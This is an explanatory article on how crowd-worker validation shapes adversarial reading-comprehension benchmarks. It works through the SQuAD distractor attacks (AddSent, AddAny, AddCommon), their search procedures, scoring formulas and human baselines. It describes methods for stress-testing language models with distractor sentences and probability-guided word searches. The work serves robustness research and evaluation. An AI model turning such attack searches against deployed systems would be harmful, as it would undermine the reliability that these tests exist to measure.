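# Crowd-Worker Validation of Adversarial Test Sets: How Human Filtering Shapes What a Benchmark Measures

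## What is an adversarial test set, and why do people check it?

In machine learning, a test set is a collection of items that researchers keep out of a model's training data and later use to score the model. Each item pairs an input with an official answer, also called the key or the label. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the official one. In an adversarial test set, the makers have altered, written or selected the items so that models get them wrong. Before they use such a set, they often pay crowd workers, people who do small tasks on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, to check it. This check is called human validation.

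Much of the vocabulary comes from Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They worked with SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which holds 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles. Each question concerns one paragraph, and the answer is always a stretch of words in that paragraph. For a model $f$, they write standard accuracy as

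$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D_{\text{test}}} v\big((p,q,a), f\big)$$

Here $p$ is the paragraph, $q$ is the question, $a$ is the official answer, and $|D_{\text{test}}|$ is the number of items in the test set $D_{\text{test}}$. The function $v$ gives the model's score on one item. For SQuAD this is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. If the official answer is "John Elway" and the model returns "Elway", precision is 1 because every returned word is right, and recall is 1/2 because only half of the words in the official answer were returned. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2/3.

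An average of this kind rewards any habit that works on most items. When a paragraph mentions a single year, a model can answer a "when" question by picking out the year, whatever the sentence around it means. To expose such habits, Jia and Liang put an adversary $A$ between the test set and the model:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{test}}|} \sum_{(p,q,a) \in D_{\text{test}}} v\big(A(p,q,a,f), f\big)$$

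The adversary is a function that takes an item, and optionally the model, and returns a new item $(p', q', a')$. The rest of the formula stays the same. In one of their examples, the question is which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the model correctly answers John Elway. When they add a sentence to the end of the paragraph saying that a quarterback, Jeff Dean, "had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model answers Jeff Dean. Across sixteen models of the time, additions like this cut the average F1 score from 75.4% to 36.4%.

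That second figure is informative only if the adversary meets two requirements. The new item must be valid, meaning that a human reader would judge $a'$ to be the correct answer to $q'$ given $p'$. Otherwise, a model can lose points for reading correctly. The new item must also be close to the original, though Jia and Liang do not define closeness precisely. If it isn't close, the drop in score is hard to interpret, since the new items might be harder questions about something else.

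### Why text needs checking more than images do

The idea of adversarial examples reached language research from computer vision, where validity is cheap. Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, reproduces a well-known case: an image classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 58% confidence, and after the addition of a faint pattern of noise it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99% confidence. The attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount $\varepsilon$. For an image $x$, the permitted alterations therefore form a neighbourhood

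$$N(x) = \{x' : \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $x_i$ is the value of the $i$-th pixel. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough that people cannot see the difference, the label "panda" holds for every image in the neighbourhood. Closeness brings validity with it, and nobody has to inspect the pictures one at a time.

Text has no such $\varepsilon$. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ in two words, but only one of them could answer a question about Tesla. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable, so makers of text attacks have to say which differences they will tolerate. The paper names four constraints and shows how to break each by changing a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to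 a summer's day?" Writing "winter's" for "summer's" changes the meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar. Spelling "summer" as "5umm3r" (and altering the other words to match) strays too far from the original characters. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same, but a reader will suspect tampering.

The "winter's" edit is the difficult case because it keeps the grammar intact and changes few letters. A program can count changed characters, and a grammar checker can catch "I compares", but whether the official answer is still correct depends on the text's meaning and on the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of sorting passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. In 2017 the practical way to settle such questions was to ask people.

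### Overstability and oversensitivity

The panda and quarterback examples illustrate opposite faults. In the panda example, the image classifier reacts to a change that makes no difference, which Jia and Liang call oversensitivity. The counterpart in language is a model that changes its answer after an edit that preserves the meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, found that doubling a question mark can change a model's answer. A reading-comprehension model answered 1,230 km to "How long is the Rhine?" but "more than 1,050,000" to "How long is the Rhine??". The extra question mark turned 3% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

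Overstability is failing to notice that a small change of wording has changed the meaning. The model that answers "Jeff Dean" treats a sentence about jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV as if it were about age 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The two faults require different checks. Checkers must confirm that an edit kept the meaning in a test of oversensitivity, while in a test of overstability with added sentences they must confirm that the new sentence does not answer the question, even if it closely resembles it.

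Later models show both kinds of behaviour, though to very different degrees. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, none newer than the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 generation. They used ordinary paraphrases that had not been chosen to make models fail. Average accuracy mostly changed by five points or less, but answers switched between right and wrong on up to 23% of questions.

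The nearest recent parallels for overstability come from mathematics and engineering. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed maths problems, so that the original answer became a given and one of the original givens became the unknown. Open models returned the original problem's answer in 0.2% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the dataset. The paper acknowledges that memorised answers may explain some of these cases. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) paired 30 solvable mechanics problems with twins in which one changed value or premise makes the situation impossible. GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 impossible twins, while Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three. A wrong final verdict does not always mean that the model failed to notice the flaw. Three other recent models failed to reject 12 impossible twins between them,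 but in 11 of those replies the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected problem and still marked the original as solved.

### Three ways to build a set, and four jobs for the people who check it

Makers of adversarial test sets can alter existing items. Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, adds a distractor sentence to the paragraph, while Ribeiro and colleagues rephrase the question. The altered item keeps the original's official answer, which may no longer be correct after the edit.

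They can also use model-in-the-loop collection, in which people write items while a live model answers, and keep the items it gets wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a small version in which workers had ten attempts to reword an item without changing its meaning, and saw immediately whether the model's prediction had changed. When the writer composes the whole item, the official answer is also new, so someone else must confirm it.

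They can instead gather a large pool of candidates, run one or more models on it, and keep only the items the models get wrong. This failure screen needs no clever editing, but an item with a wrong official answer will also look like a model failure. Yang and Wang used a score that did not depend on model answers to pick the hardest tenth of their standard problems.

However the test set is made, "humans validated the data" can refer to four different jobs. In one, workers edit machine-made sentences into normal English. In another, they approve or reject finished candidates. AddSent uses separate groups of workers for these two jobs.

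A third job is to answer the item without seeing the official answer, so that the makers can check whether the two agree. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), participants label both altered and unaltered texts this way. People make mistakes on ordinary text too, so only the extra disagreement on altered text is evidence that the alterations damaged the items. The study treats naturalness separately, which covers whether a text has grammatical errors and whether readers suspect tampering.

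The fourth reason to check a test set is to get a human baseline to compare with the model's score. Jia and Liang showed each item to three workers and took a majority vote. People scored 92.6 F1 on the original items and 89.2 when the paragraph included one randomly chosen approved sentence. Without those numbers, a reader could not tell whether the models' scores fell sharply because the models read poorly or because the test was confusing.

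In both re-answering and baseline work, the worker reads a question and answers it. When that answer differs from the official one, the mismatch counts against the item in re-answering but against the worker in a baseline. If a test's makers discard every item their workers miss and then report those same workers' score on the remaining items as human performance, the score is guaranteed to be perfect.

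### One item, four added sentences

An invented example shows how much the checkers' possible criteria can differ. Suppose the paragraph reads "The stone bridge at Corrin opened in 1832 and carries the road to the harbour." The question is "When did the stone bridge at Corrin open?", and the official answer is 1832. The checkers have four candidate sentences to approve or reject.

| Added sentence | Fluent? | Resembles the question? | Item still valid? |
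|---|---|---|---|
| The wooden bridge at Corrin opened in 1790. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The stone bridge at Corrin opened in 1835. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wooden bridge of Corrin it open at 1790. | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bakers in Corrin sell rye bread on Saturdays. | Yes | No | Yes |

A worker who judges only whether a sentence reads well will accept the 1835 sentence, even though it ruins the item by giving the question a second answer. The same worker will reject the garbled sentence about the wooden bridge, even though it leaves the official answer unchanged and might well fool a model. Judging sentences by their resemblance to the question works no better, because it cannot separate the 1790 sentence from the 1835 one. The only problem with the sentence about bakers is that it is unlikely to fool a model.

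The wording of the instruction therefore matters. Morris and colleagues object to the common practice of asking how "similar" an altered text is to the original, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words but mean different things. They recommend asking whether the change preserves the meaning. For an added sentence, the corresponding question is whether it gives the reader any reason to change the answer. Careful readers would probably still disagree about "The stone bridge at Corrin reopened in 1851", which is a good reason to ask more than one.

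### What the score is supposed to measure

A test set's score is meant to represent a general ability, such as reading comprehension. Psychologists call such an ability a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity and only 32.4% compared models with a human baseline.

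A test can consist entirely of valid items and still have weak construct validity. Jia and Liang retrained one model on paragraphs with machine-made distractor sentences, and its F1 score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and used different fake answers. The retrained model scored 39.2, against 34.3 for the model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026), in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, report that a small model matched the official answer exactly on 89.89% of AddSent items, but the same doubt applies to this score because they had included AddSent items in the model's training.

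Human validation also affects construct validity by changing which alterations are in the neighbourhood $N(x)$. The workers' instructions determine which alterations are permitted in a text set that people have checked, as $\varepsilon$ does for images. In the strict version of adversarial evaluation that Jia's dissertation sets out, a model gets credit for an item only if it is right on every permitted alteration. If a class of alterations is removed from $N(x)$, the model's score can therefore only rise or stay the same.

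Some of those removals are clearly necessary, including that of the 1835 sentence, but others are choices. Requiring every sentence to be grammatical removes word salad, along with any failure that only word salad provokes. Requiring an edited question to keep its original meaning lets the set catch oversensitivity but not overstability. Each acceptance rule therefore also determines which failures can appear in the test. A high score may mean that the model reads well, or that the workers, following their instructions, had already removed the items it would have failed.

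## How did crowd workers edit and approve the adversarial SQuAD sentences?

In AddSent, software generates distractor sentences in three automatic steps, and crowd workers decide in a fourth step which of them enter the test. This fourth step affects both how many questions get a distractor and how many chances a model has to be fooled on each. Jia and Liang applied AddSent to 1,000 questions drawn at random from SQuAD's development set, since the official test set is not public.

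### From a question to a distractor

The paper's main example is the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" The program first changes the question so that it is about something else. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a database of relations between English words, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a table that places words with similar uses close together in space, so "ABC" becomes "NBC". If the program finds nothing to change, it returns the original item.

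The second step supplies a fake answer of the same type as the true one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the labels a grammar-tagging program assigns, and chose one fake answer by hand for each. In the ABC example, the program labels the true answer as a proper noun but not as a named entity such as a person or a place, and the fake answer for that type is "Central Park". The fake answer for people is "Jeff Dean", the quarterback in the Super Bowl example.

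About fifty hand-written rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. One rule, for questions that begin with "what" or "which" and a noun phrase, produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." This statement goes at the end of the paragraph. Jia and Liang call that choice somewhat arbitrary, but putting it at the beginning would displace the topic sentence, and putting it in the middle might separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

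Jia explains in his dissertation that such a crude sentence works because the answer is always somewhere in the paragraph. A model only has to pick the stretch of words that looks most related to the question, without checking that the text supports the answer. Picking is easy when a paragraph has few plausible candidates, and AddSent adds another.

### Five editors and three checkers

The Central Park sentence is grammatical, but many of the raw sentences are not. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" the rules produce "Tadakatsu moved the city of Chicago to in 1881." Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each correct the raw sentence independently, which gives up to five versions. In the slides for their talk, Jia and Liang show three for this item: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", "Tadakatsu moved to Chicago in 1881" and "In 1881, Tadakatsu moved to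 the city of Chicago". The three mean the same thing but differ in which words they share with the question or in the order of those words, so one version may mislead a model when another does not.

Three more workers then remove versions that are ungrammatical or that contradict the true answer. A distractor doesn't have to be true, so a sentence saying that Central Park has a television division can pass.

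Jia and Liang do not give the wording of the instructions or say how many of the three workers had to object before a version was rejected. The voting rule could matter a good deal. Suppose each worker independently approves a sound sentence 90% of the time. Then 97% of sound sentences survive if two approvals are enough, but only 73% survive if all three workers must approve.

The approved sentences feed two tests. AddSent tries each of them on the model in turn and records the worst answer. AddOneSent adds one approved sentence at random, so it needs no access to the model, and every model faces the same text. (The same paper's AddAny and AddCommon attacks add strings of words that no worker edits or approves.)

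### The scores

Jia and Liang developed the method on four models and then tested it on twelve others. All sixteen did much worse. The table gives F1 scores. The sixteen-model average for AddOneSent was calculated from the models' individual results, and the BERT row comes from Jia's dissertation, which reports tests of five later systems.

| Who answered | Original items | AddOneSent (one random sentence) | AddSent (worst sentence) |
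|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, the weakest of the sixteen | 50.4 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| Average of the sixteen models | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| Mnemonic Reader (single), the best of the sixteen on AddSent | 78.5 | 56.0 | 46.6 |
| BERT ensemble, a later system | 91.5 | 70.7 | 61.1 |
| Crowd workers | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

AddSent records the worst answer, while AddOneSent uses a random sentence. Recording the worst answer lowers the sixteen models' average score by 10.2 points, about a quarter of their total fall on AddSent, and lowers people's score by 9.7 points, about three-quarters of theirs. The gap between people and the average model is therefore about 43 points on both tests, and the gap between people and the BERT ensemble is a little over 18.

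These systems are all old now, but the weakness they shared persists in other forms. *EXCISE* (2026) lists studies of distractors that leave the correct answer intact in mathematics, retrieval, reasoning and tool use. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a new language model's factual accuracy by 30–40%, relative to its accuracy with no documents. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. Unlike in AddSent, the documents supplied with the question did not contain the answer, so the model had to know it already.

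### What got past the checkers

To check the workers' work, Jia and Liang read 100 randomly chosen failures of the BiDAF ensemble, which combines several trained copies of the model. They found one sentence that a reader could take as answering the question. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", a GloVe neighbour with almost the same meaning, so the sentence still contradicted the true answer. The first step relies on neighbouring words having different meanings, as "ABC" and "NBC" do. When they are near-synonyms, only the checkers can catch the problem, and here they approved the sentence.

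Another seven sentences had small grammatical errors that did not make them hard to understand, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters."

One bad item in 100 is a good result, though with a sample that small the true rate could be as high as about 5%. The sample was drawn from model failures, so it probably makes the workers look slightly worse than they were, since an added sentence that really answers the question is especially likely to produce a "failure". The check cannot detect cases where workers wrongly rejected a sound distractor, because those sentences never reached the test.

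The same 100 failures also show that the workers did more than correct grammar. Most of the sentences contained the changes the program was designed to make. Seventy-five had a different name, 33 an antonym and 17 a different number or date, and some had more than one of these. But seven contained other changes that workers introduced while editing. For a question about the "Kalven Report", one sentence contained the phrase "The statement Kalven cited". For "How does Kenya curb corruption?", the added sentence was "Tanzania is curbing corruption", and the model answered "corruption".

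The Tanzania sentence is grammatical and contradicts nothing, so it meets both conditions for approval. But it contains nothing that would answer a "how" question. AddSent was built to make models choose a well-formed rival answer of the right type, so the model's mistake here, though real, is of a different kind. Such cases make up seven in 100, too few to move the average much, but they mean that the editors wrote a small part of the test themselves.

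*Power in Numbers* (2024), a later project, used no crowd workers. GPT-3.5 wrote five distractors for each SQuAD question, and a program rejected any response that did not contain exactly five sentences or that included the correct answer. This method is cheap, and it left 8,992 evaluation questions, 15% fewer than the original set. But checking whether a sentence contains the correct answer is a poor substitute for checking whether it contradicts that answer. The invented sentence saying the stone bridge at Corrin opened in 1835 would pass, because it doesn't contain the correct answer, 1832.

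### Items that received no sentence

If no version wins approval, AddSent scores the model on the original item. Those items stay in the average, so the published score blends two quite different things:

$$\mathrm{Adv} = c\,S_{\text{altered}} + (1-c)\,S_{\text{unaltered}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of items with at least one approved sentence, $S_{\text{altered}}$ is the model's score on those items, and $S_{\text{unaltered}}$ is its score on the rest.

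The paper does not give $c$, but the released files allow an estimate. Hugging Face's dataset card for *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* lists 3,560 rows for AddSent and 1,787 for AddOneSent. Both files mix original items with altered copies, which have an extra worker code in their identifiers. If each file contains all 1,000 originals, AddOneSent has 787 altered copies, one for each item that received a sentence. AddSent has 2,560, or about 3.25 per item. Five editors per item could have produced at most 3,935 versions, so roughly two-thirds of that maximum were kept.

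With $c = 0.787$, we can estimate the sixteen models' average score on the altered items alone. If they scored their usual 75.4 on the 213 unaltered items, those items contribute 0.213 × 75.4, or about 16 points, to the overall average of 36.4. The altered items contribute the remaining 20.3 points, and dividing by 0.787 gives a score of 25.8 on questions that had a distractor, about ten points below the overall average. The unaltered items may have been easier or harder than average, but if the models scored anywhere from 65 to 85 on them, the score on altered items stays between 23 and 29.

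The approval rate alone could have changed the headline average substantially. Equally good models facing equally good distractors would have averaged 50.6 (0.5 × 25.8 + 0.5 × 75.4) if only half the items had received a sentence, and 25.8 if every item had received one.

Some of the 213 questions without an approved adversarial sentence must lack one because the program found no word to change. The counts do not separate these from questions on which the checkers rejected every version. A stricter grammar standard would increase the number of questions with every version rejected, and each one would move the model's score back towards its ordinary score.

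### Items that received several

Extra approvals push the score down. Suppose an item has $k$ approved sentences, and each independently fools the model with probability $q$. The model escapes only if it resists all of them, so the chance that it fails the item is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 0.3$, the chance of failure rises from 30% with one sentence to 66% with three and 83% with five, even though the model's reading ability is the same in each case.

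The AddOneSent results show that the real effect was smaller. Removing the 213 unaltered items from the AddOneSent average, as above, leaves a score of 38.8 on items with one random distractor. If F1 is treated as the share of questions answered correctly, a single sentence spoiled about 49% of the answers that the average model would otherwise have got right. If 3.25 such sentences had acted independently, they would have spoiled 88% and left a score of about 9, but the actual score was 25.8. Items differ in how many sentences they have, which raises the predicted score, but only to about 18 even with the most uneven split, where every item has either one sentence or five.

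The formula matches the observed score when $k$ is about 1.6, so the three or four edited versions lowered the score about as much as 1.6 independent ones would have.

This makes sense because the versions are corrections of one raw sentence, with the same fake answer and usually the same substitutions. Questions also differ in how easily a distractor can compete with the true passage. Jia and Liang found that the question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the BiDAF ensemble's successes, compared with 21.0% of its failures. Questions of eight words or fewer were also safer, making up 32.7% of successes and 11.8% of failures. Changing one word can make the distractor irrelevant to a short question, but it leaves many matching words when the question is long.

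Some versions are also harder for models in general. The single BiDAF model scored 45.7 with random approved sentences, 34.3 with the sentences that hurt it most, and 40.3 with sentences chosen to hurt a different model, Match-LSTM. Nearly half of the drop from choosing the worst sentence therefore carried over from Match-LSTM to BiDAF.

Later researchers kept the rule of recording a model's worst result among the variants. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) applied it even when the distractor moved to the start of the paragraph or to a random position. In *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (2020), Fajcik, Jon and Smrz applied it to the 3,560 rows.

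The released file contains all the approved versions, so whoever computes the score has to choose the worst one. This step is easy to miss, and the documentation is confusing about it. The dataset card describes AddSent as never querying the model, while the Hugging Face loading script describes it as picking the sentence that most confuses the model. Averaging over the rows counts each version as a separate question and gives the 1,000 unaltered originals 28% of the weight. By the estimates above, the sixteen models of 2017 would then score about 49 instead of 36.4.

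Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh seem to have scored every item in the AddSent file, since one of their breakdowns of a small model's results adds up to exactly 3,560 items. If they scored their larger model the same way, its 68.9% exact match before any adversarial training can't be compared with the BERT ensemble's 61.1 F1. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half the file. Unless they kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split, their models trained on near-copies of the test items.

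### How much of the human drop was ordinary error?

People lost 13.1 points on AddSent. Jia and Liang argue that most of this loss came from how the score was calculated rather than from the approved sentences confusing people. Each version of an item had its own majority vote, and the human AddSent score counted the worst of them. The tested models give the same answer whenever they see the same paragraph, but a new group of people may slip up on a question that the last group answered correctly, and taking the worst result from several groups counts these slips against the human score.

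The formula from the previous section allows a rough test of the argument. People fell 7.4 points short of a perfect score on the original items, so suppose each vote has a 7.4% chance of going wrong for ordinary reasons. Over 3.25 votes, the chance of at least one error is about 22%. Allowing for the 213 unaltered items, people whom the distractors never affected would score about 81 on AddSent. The actual human score was 79.5, so by this estimate ordinary error explains 11.6 points of the 13.1-point drop from the original items.

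That is too generous to the argument, because it assumes that each group's mistakes are independent of the others'. Every group may get an ambiguous question wrong, and then asking more groups doesn't lower the score further. The AddOneSent score shows that this happened to some extent. People scored about 88 on its items, which each had one random distractor. If errors at that rate had been independent across 3.25 versions, the overall AddSent score would have been about 72, well below the actual 79.5. A $k$ of about 2.2 reproduces the actual score. With that value, ordinary error alone lowers the human score to about 86, which accounts for only half of the drop.

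Jia and Liang also found that when people answered the original item correctly but got the altered version wrong, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the added sentence, compared with 96.6% for the models. This is the best evidence that people and models failed for different reasons.

If F1 is again treated as the share of correct answers, people failed 20.5% of AddSent items, and up to 7.4% may be items they had also missed in their original form. New failures therefore made up between 13.1% and 20.5% of the set. If the added sentence caused 27.3% of these, it accounts for 3.6 to 5.6 points of F1, close to the 3.4 points that people lost on AddOneSent. The true effect could be larger, since an added sentence may distract a reader without supplying the wrong answer.

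Jia and Liang attribute "much" of the drop in human performance to unrelated mistakes in their text, but write "mostly" in a caption. "Much" is a safe claim. "Mostly" is probably right too, but that depends on how often different groups miss the same question. They could have measured this by showing the same unaltered item to several groups, which they discuss only as a thought experiment. They suggest that with five groups, "chances are" at least one would make a mistake. At a 7.4% error rate, the probability is 32%, so for a typical item it is more likely that none would.

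The size of this effect matters more as models improve. Fajcik and colleagues tested the language model ALBERT-xxlarge, which scored 94.8 F1 on ordinary SQuAD and 74.8 on AddSent, less than five points below the human score of 79.5. But random mistakes lower the human score, and a deterministic model does not make them. A model that scored 94.8 on the original questions and 79.5 on AddSent would match the crowd workers, yet it would have lost about 15 points to the distractors, around three times the loss that distractors can be shown to cause in people.

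## Which model failures does a fluency requirement leave in, and which does it remove?

The AddSent checkers protect the official answer by rejecting contradictions. Rejecting bad grammar only limits the test to failures that well-formed English can cause. AddAny and AddCommon, from the same 2017 paper, show some of the failures this excludes. Both add ten-word strings that no one checks, and Jia and Liang ran them on four models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM.

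### How the search for ten words works

AddAny begins with ten random words from the 1,000 most frequent in the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. The candidates for each position are 20 random common words and all the words of the question. AddAny tries every candidate there while keeping the other nine words fixed. Each time, it adds the string $s$ to the paragraph $p$ and asks the model $f$ how probable it considers each possible answer $\hat a$ to the question $q$. From these probabilities it calculates the model's expected score against the official answer $a$:

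$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{F1}] = \sum_{\hat a} P_f(\hat a \mid p+s,\, q)\;\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a)$$

AddAny keeps the candidate word with the lowest expected score and moves to the next position. The search stops as soon as the model's top answer shares no words with the official one. If three passes through the string don't achieve this, it starts four more random strings and works on all five for up to three more passes.

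AddAny's search depends on seeing the model's probabilities. If a candidate word lowers the probability of "Prague" from 0.90 to 0.85, the model still answers "Prague", so an attacker who saw only the answer could not tell that the word had helped. AddAny measures the drop, keeps the word and tries to lower the probability further at the next position.

AddCommon runs the same search but leaves the question's words off the candidate list. The table gives the average F1 score of the four models. The query counts are upper limits for an eight-word question such as "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?"

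| Attack | What it adds | Queries to the model per item | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | One random approved sentence | 0 | 43.4 |
| AddSent | The worst approved sentence | 5 | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | Ten common words | 3,600 | 46.1 |
| AddAny | Ten common words or question words | 5,040 | 6.7 |

### What the unchecked strings reveal

Jia and Liang read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures on AddAny and found no string that contradicted the correct answer, so invalid items do not explain the drop to 6.7. The same check on the approved AddSent sentences found one contradiction in 100. A string without grammar asserts nothing, so it is unlikely to contradict the answer. At least in this test, items did not need to be fluent to be valid.

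AddAny and AddCommon both produce ungrammatical strings of words and have the same kind of access to the model, so the 39-point gap between them comes almost entirely from AddAny's use of words from the question. Models that look for text resembling the question are misled by a jumble of its words, much as they are by a grammatical sentence that copies its wording. AddSent exploits the same weakness with grammatical sentences, so a fluency requirement leaves it in the test.

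AddCommon points to a different failure. It lowers the average by almost 30 points, although its words are not deliberately taken from the question. Some overlap will occur by chance, because words such as "did" and "in" are common, but the added string contains neither a near-copy of the question nor a fake answer chosen to match the type of the true one. These models could switch from a correct answer to a wrong one because of meaningless text that did not resemble the question or a likely answer.

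A grammar check completely hides that failure. On AddSent, BiDAF's two versions do equally poorly, with the single model scoring 34.3 and the ensemble 34.2. On AddCommon, the ensemble scores 52.6 and the single model 41.7, a gap more than twice as large as on ordinary questions. Match-LSTM's two versions are about two points apart on AddSent and twelve apart on AddCommon. Anyone choosing between versions by their AddSent scores alone would miss these larger gaps.

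Word salad is less harmful than a good distractor, even though AddCommon's average is close to AddOneSent's. AddOneSent leaves about a fifth of the items unaltered. If the four models scored as usual on those, they scored only about 35 on the items that received a sentence. One random approved sentence, chosen without access to the model, therefore lowered scores more than a search of up to 3,600 queries through common words.

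### Is it the fluency or the search?

The contrast between AddAny and AddSent is harder to interpret because AddAny does more than drop the grammar rule. It also makes about a thousand times as many queries, uses the model's probabilities and alters every item. Only the last difference is easy to correct for. On the items that received a sentence, AddSent's average for the four models is about 19, so uneven coverage accounts for roughly half of the 25-point gap. The rest could come from the missing grammar or from the extra search.

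Jia and Liang's transfer results help a little. They took the strings or sentences chosen to defeat one model and gave them to the other three. These are the averages over all the pairings:

| Attack | F1 of the model under attack | F1 of the other three models | Share of the fall that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.1 | 89% |
| AddAny | 6.7 | 51.0 | 36% |

One explanation is that grammatical distractors exploit a weakness that all the models share, while gibberish triggers reactions specific to each one. Another is that thousands of queries tune the string to a single model's quirks, much as a model can overfit its training data.

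The ensemble results give some support to the second explanation. An ensemble averages several trained copies of a model, so a string that fools it must exploit something the copies have in common. AddAny strings built against an ensemble should therefore transfer better than strings built against a single model, and they do. Across the two architectures, other models score 51 on average when tested with the ensemble strings and 59 with the single-model strings. For AddSent, which searches among at most five sentences, the difference is only 0.3 points.

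A cleaner experiment would vary grammar and search separately on the same items. Shuffling the words of each approved AddSent sentence would remove the grammar but keep the vocabulary, without any search. A program could also search thousands of grammatical sentences with full access to the model's probabilities. If heavy search hurts transfer, the grammatical sentences it finds should transfer poorly and the shuffled ones well. If gibberish hurts transfer, the results should be reversed.

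Later work tests parts of this design, though with other tasks and models. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) tested single added words on SNLI, where a model judges how one sentence bears on another. In one setting, the random word "sisters" cut accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the word found by search, "mars", cut it to 0.1%, so search added almost nothing. In another setting, random and searched words were both fairly weak, leaving accuracy at 66.7% and 66.1% respectively. Some of the triggers are poor evidence of model failure, such as the random word "no", which can change the relation between the two sentences.

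*Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the text grammatical and compared context written from a single prompt with context found by search. In the search, a language model adds context to a multiple-choice question to favour a wrong option, then tries to answer the altered question, and the program builds on the versions that mislead the model most. Seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions, 77.4% with single-prompt context and 32.3% with searched context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the single-prompt versions and GPT-4o-mini the searched ones, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 45 points.

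Fluent attacks evidently gain from search as well. They also kept much of their effect on other models. In a larger run targeting GPT-4o-mini, that model's accuracy fell by 57 points on average, and the accuracy of six other models fell by 43, about three-quarters as much. This supports fluency as the reason AddSent transfers well and AddAny does not. The evidence is indirect because the search was much smaller than AddAny's. It used about 37,000 input tokens per question, which would allow only seven tokens for each of 5,000 queries.

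### Patterns that approval of single items cannot catch

AddSent's checkers judged one sentence at a time. Every sentence could be grammatical and compatible with the answer even if a pattern across the set made the distractors easy to recognize. The retraining experiment described earlier exposed two such patterns, the distractor's fixed position and the small stock of fake answers. On AddSentMod, which changes both, the retrained BiDAF model scored 39.2, compared with 70.4 on AddSent.

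For that training, Jia and Liang used the raw output of the first three steps, grammatical errors included, because paying workers to correct a sentence for every training question would have cost too much. The model still learned to resist the corrected sentences in the test, so what it had learned evidently did not depend on fluency. Its score on ordinary SQuAD questions fell only from 75.8 to 75.1, so a standard test would not have revealed a problem.

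In *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, Yicheng Wang and Mohit Bansal measured the two patterns separately. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the paragraph. It takes the fake answer from the answers to other SQuAD training questions, matching only the type, so that a place name can be any of a large number of places. They trained a newer model on three versions of the data and gave each result the same tests:

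| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor moved to the front | Moved to the front, with new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7 | 42.5 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| With AddSent distractors | 83.8 | 79.6 | 52.0 | 46.9 |
| With AddSentDiverse distractors | 83.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 |

The AddSent-trained model identified distractors mainly by their position. Moving the distractor lowered its score by 28 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. When the distractor appeared at a random place, the model still picked words from inside it in 77% of its errors. A model trained with the distractor always at the front scored 79.8 on front-placed distractors but 60.2 on ordinary AddSent.

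AddSentDiverse removed both shortcuts. The model trained on it had scores of about 77, which are lower than the AddSent-trained model's 79.6 but better evidence of resistance to distractors. They cover only the variations that Wang and Bansal tried. The distractors in all these tests come from the same rules for altering a question, so a model could have learned to recognise sentences produced by those rules.

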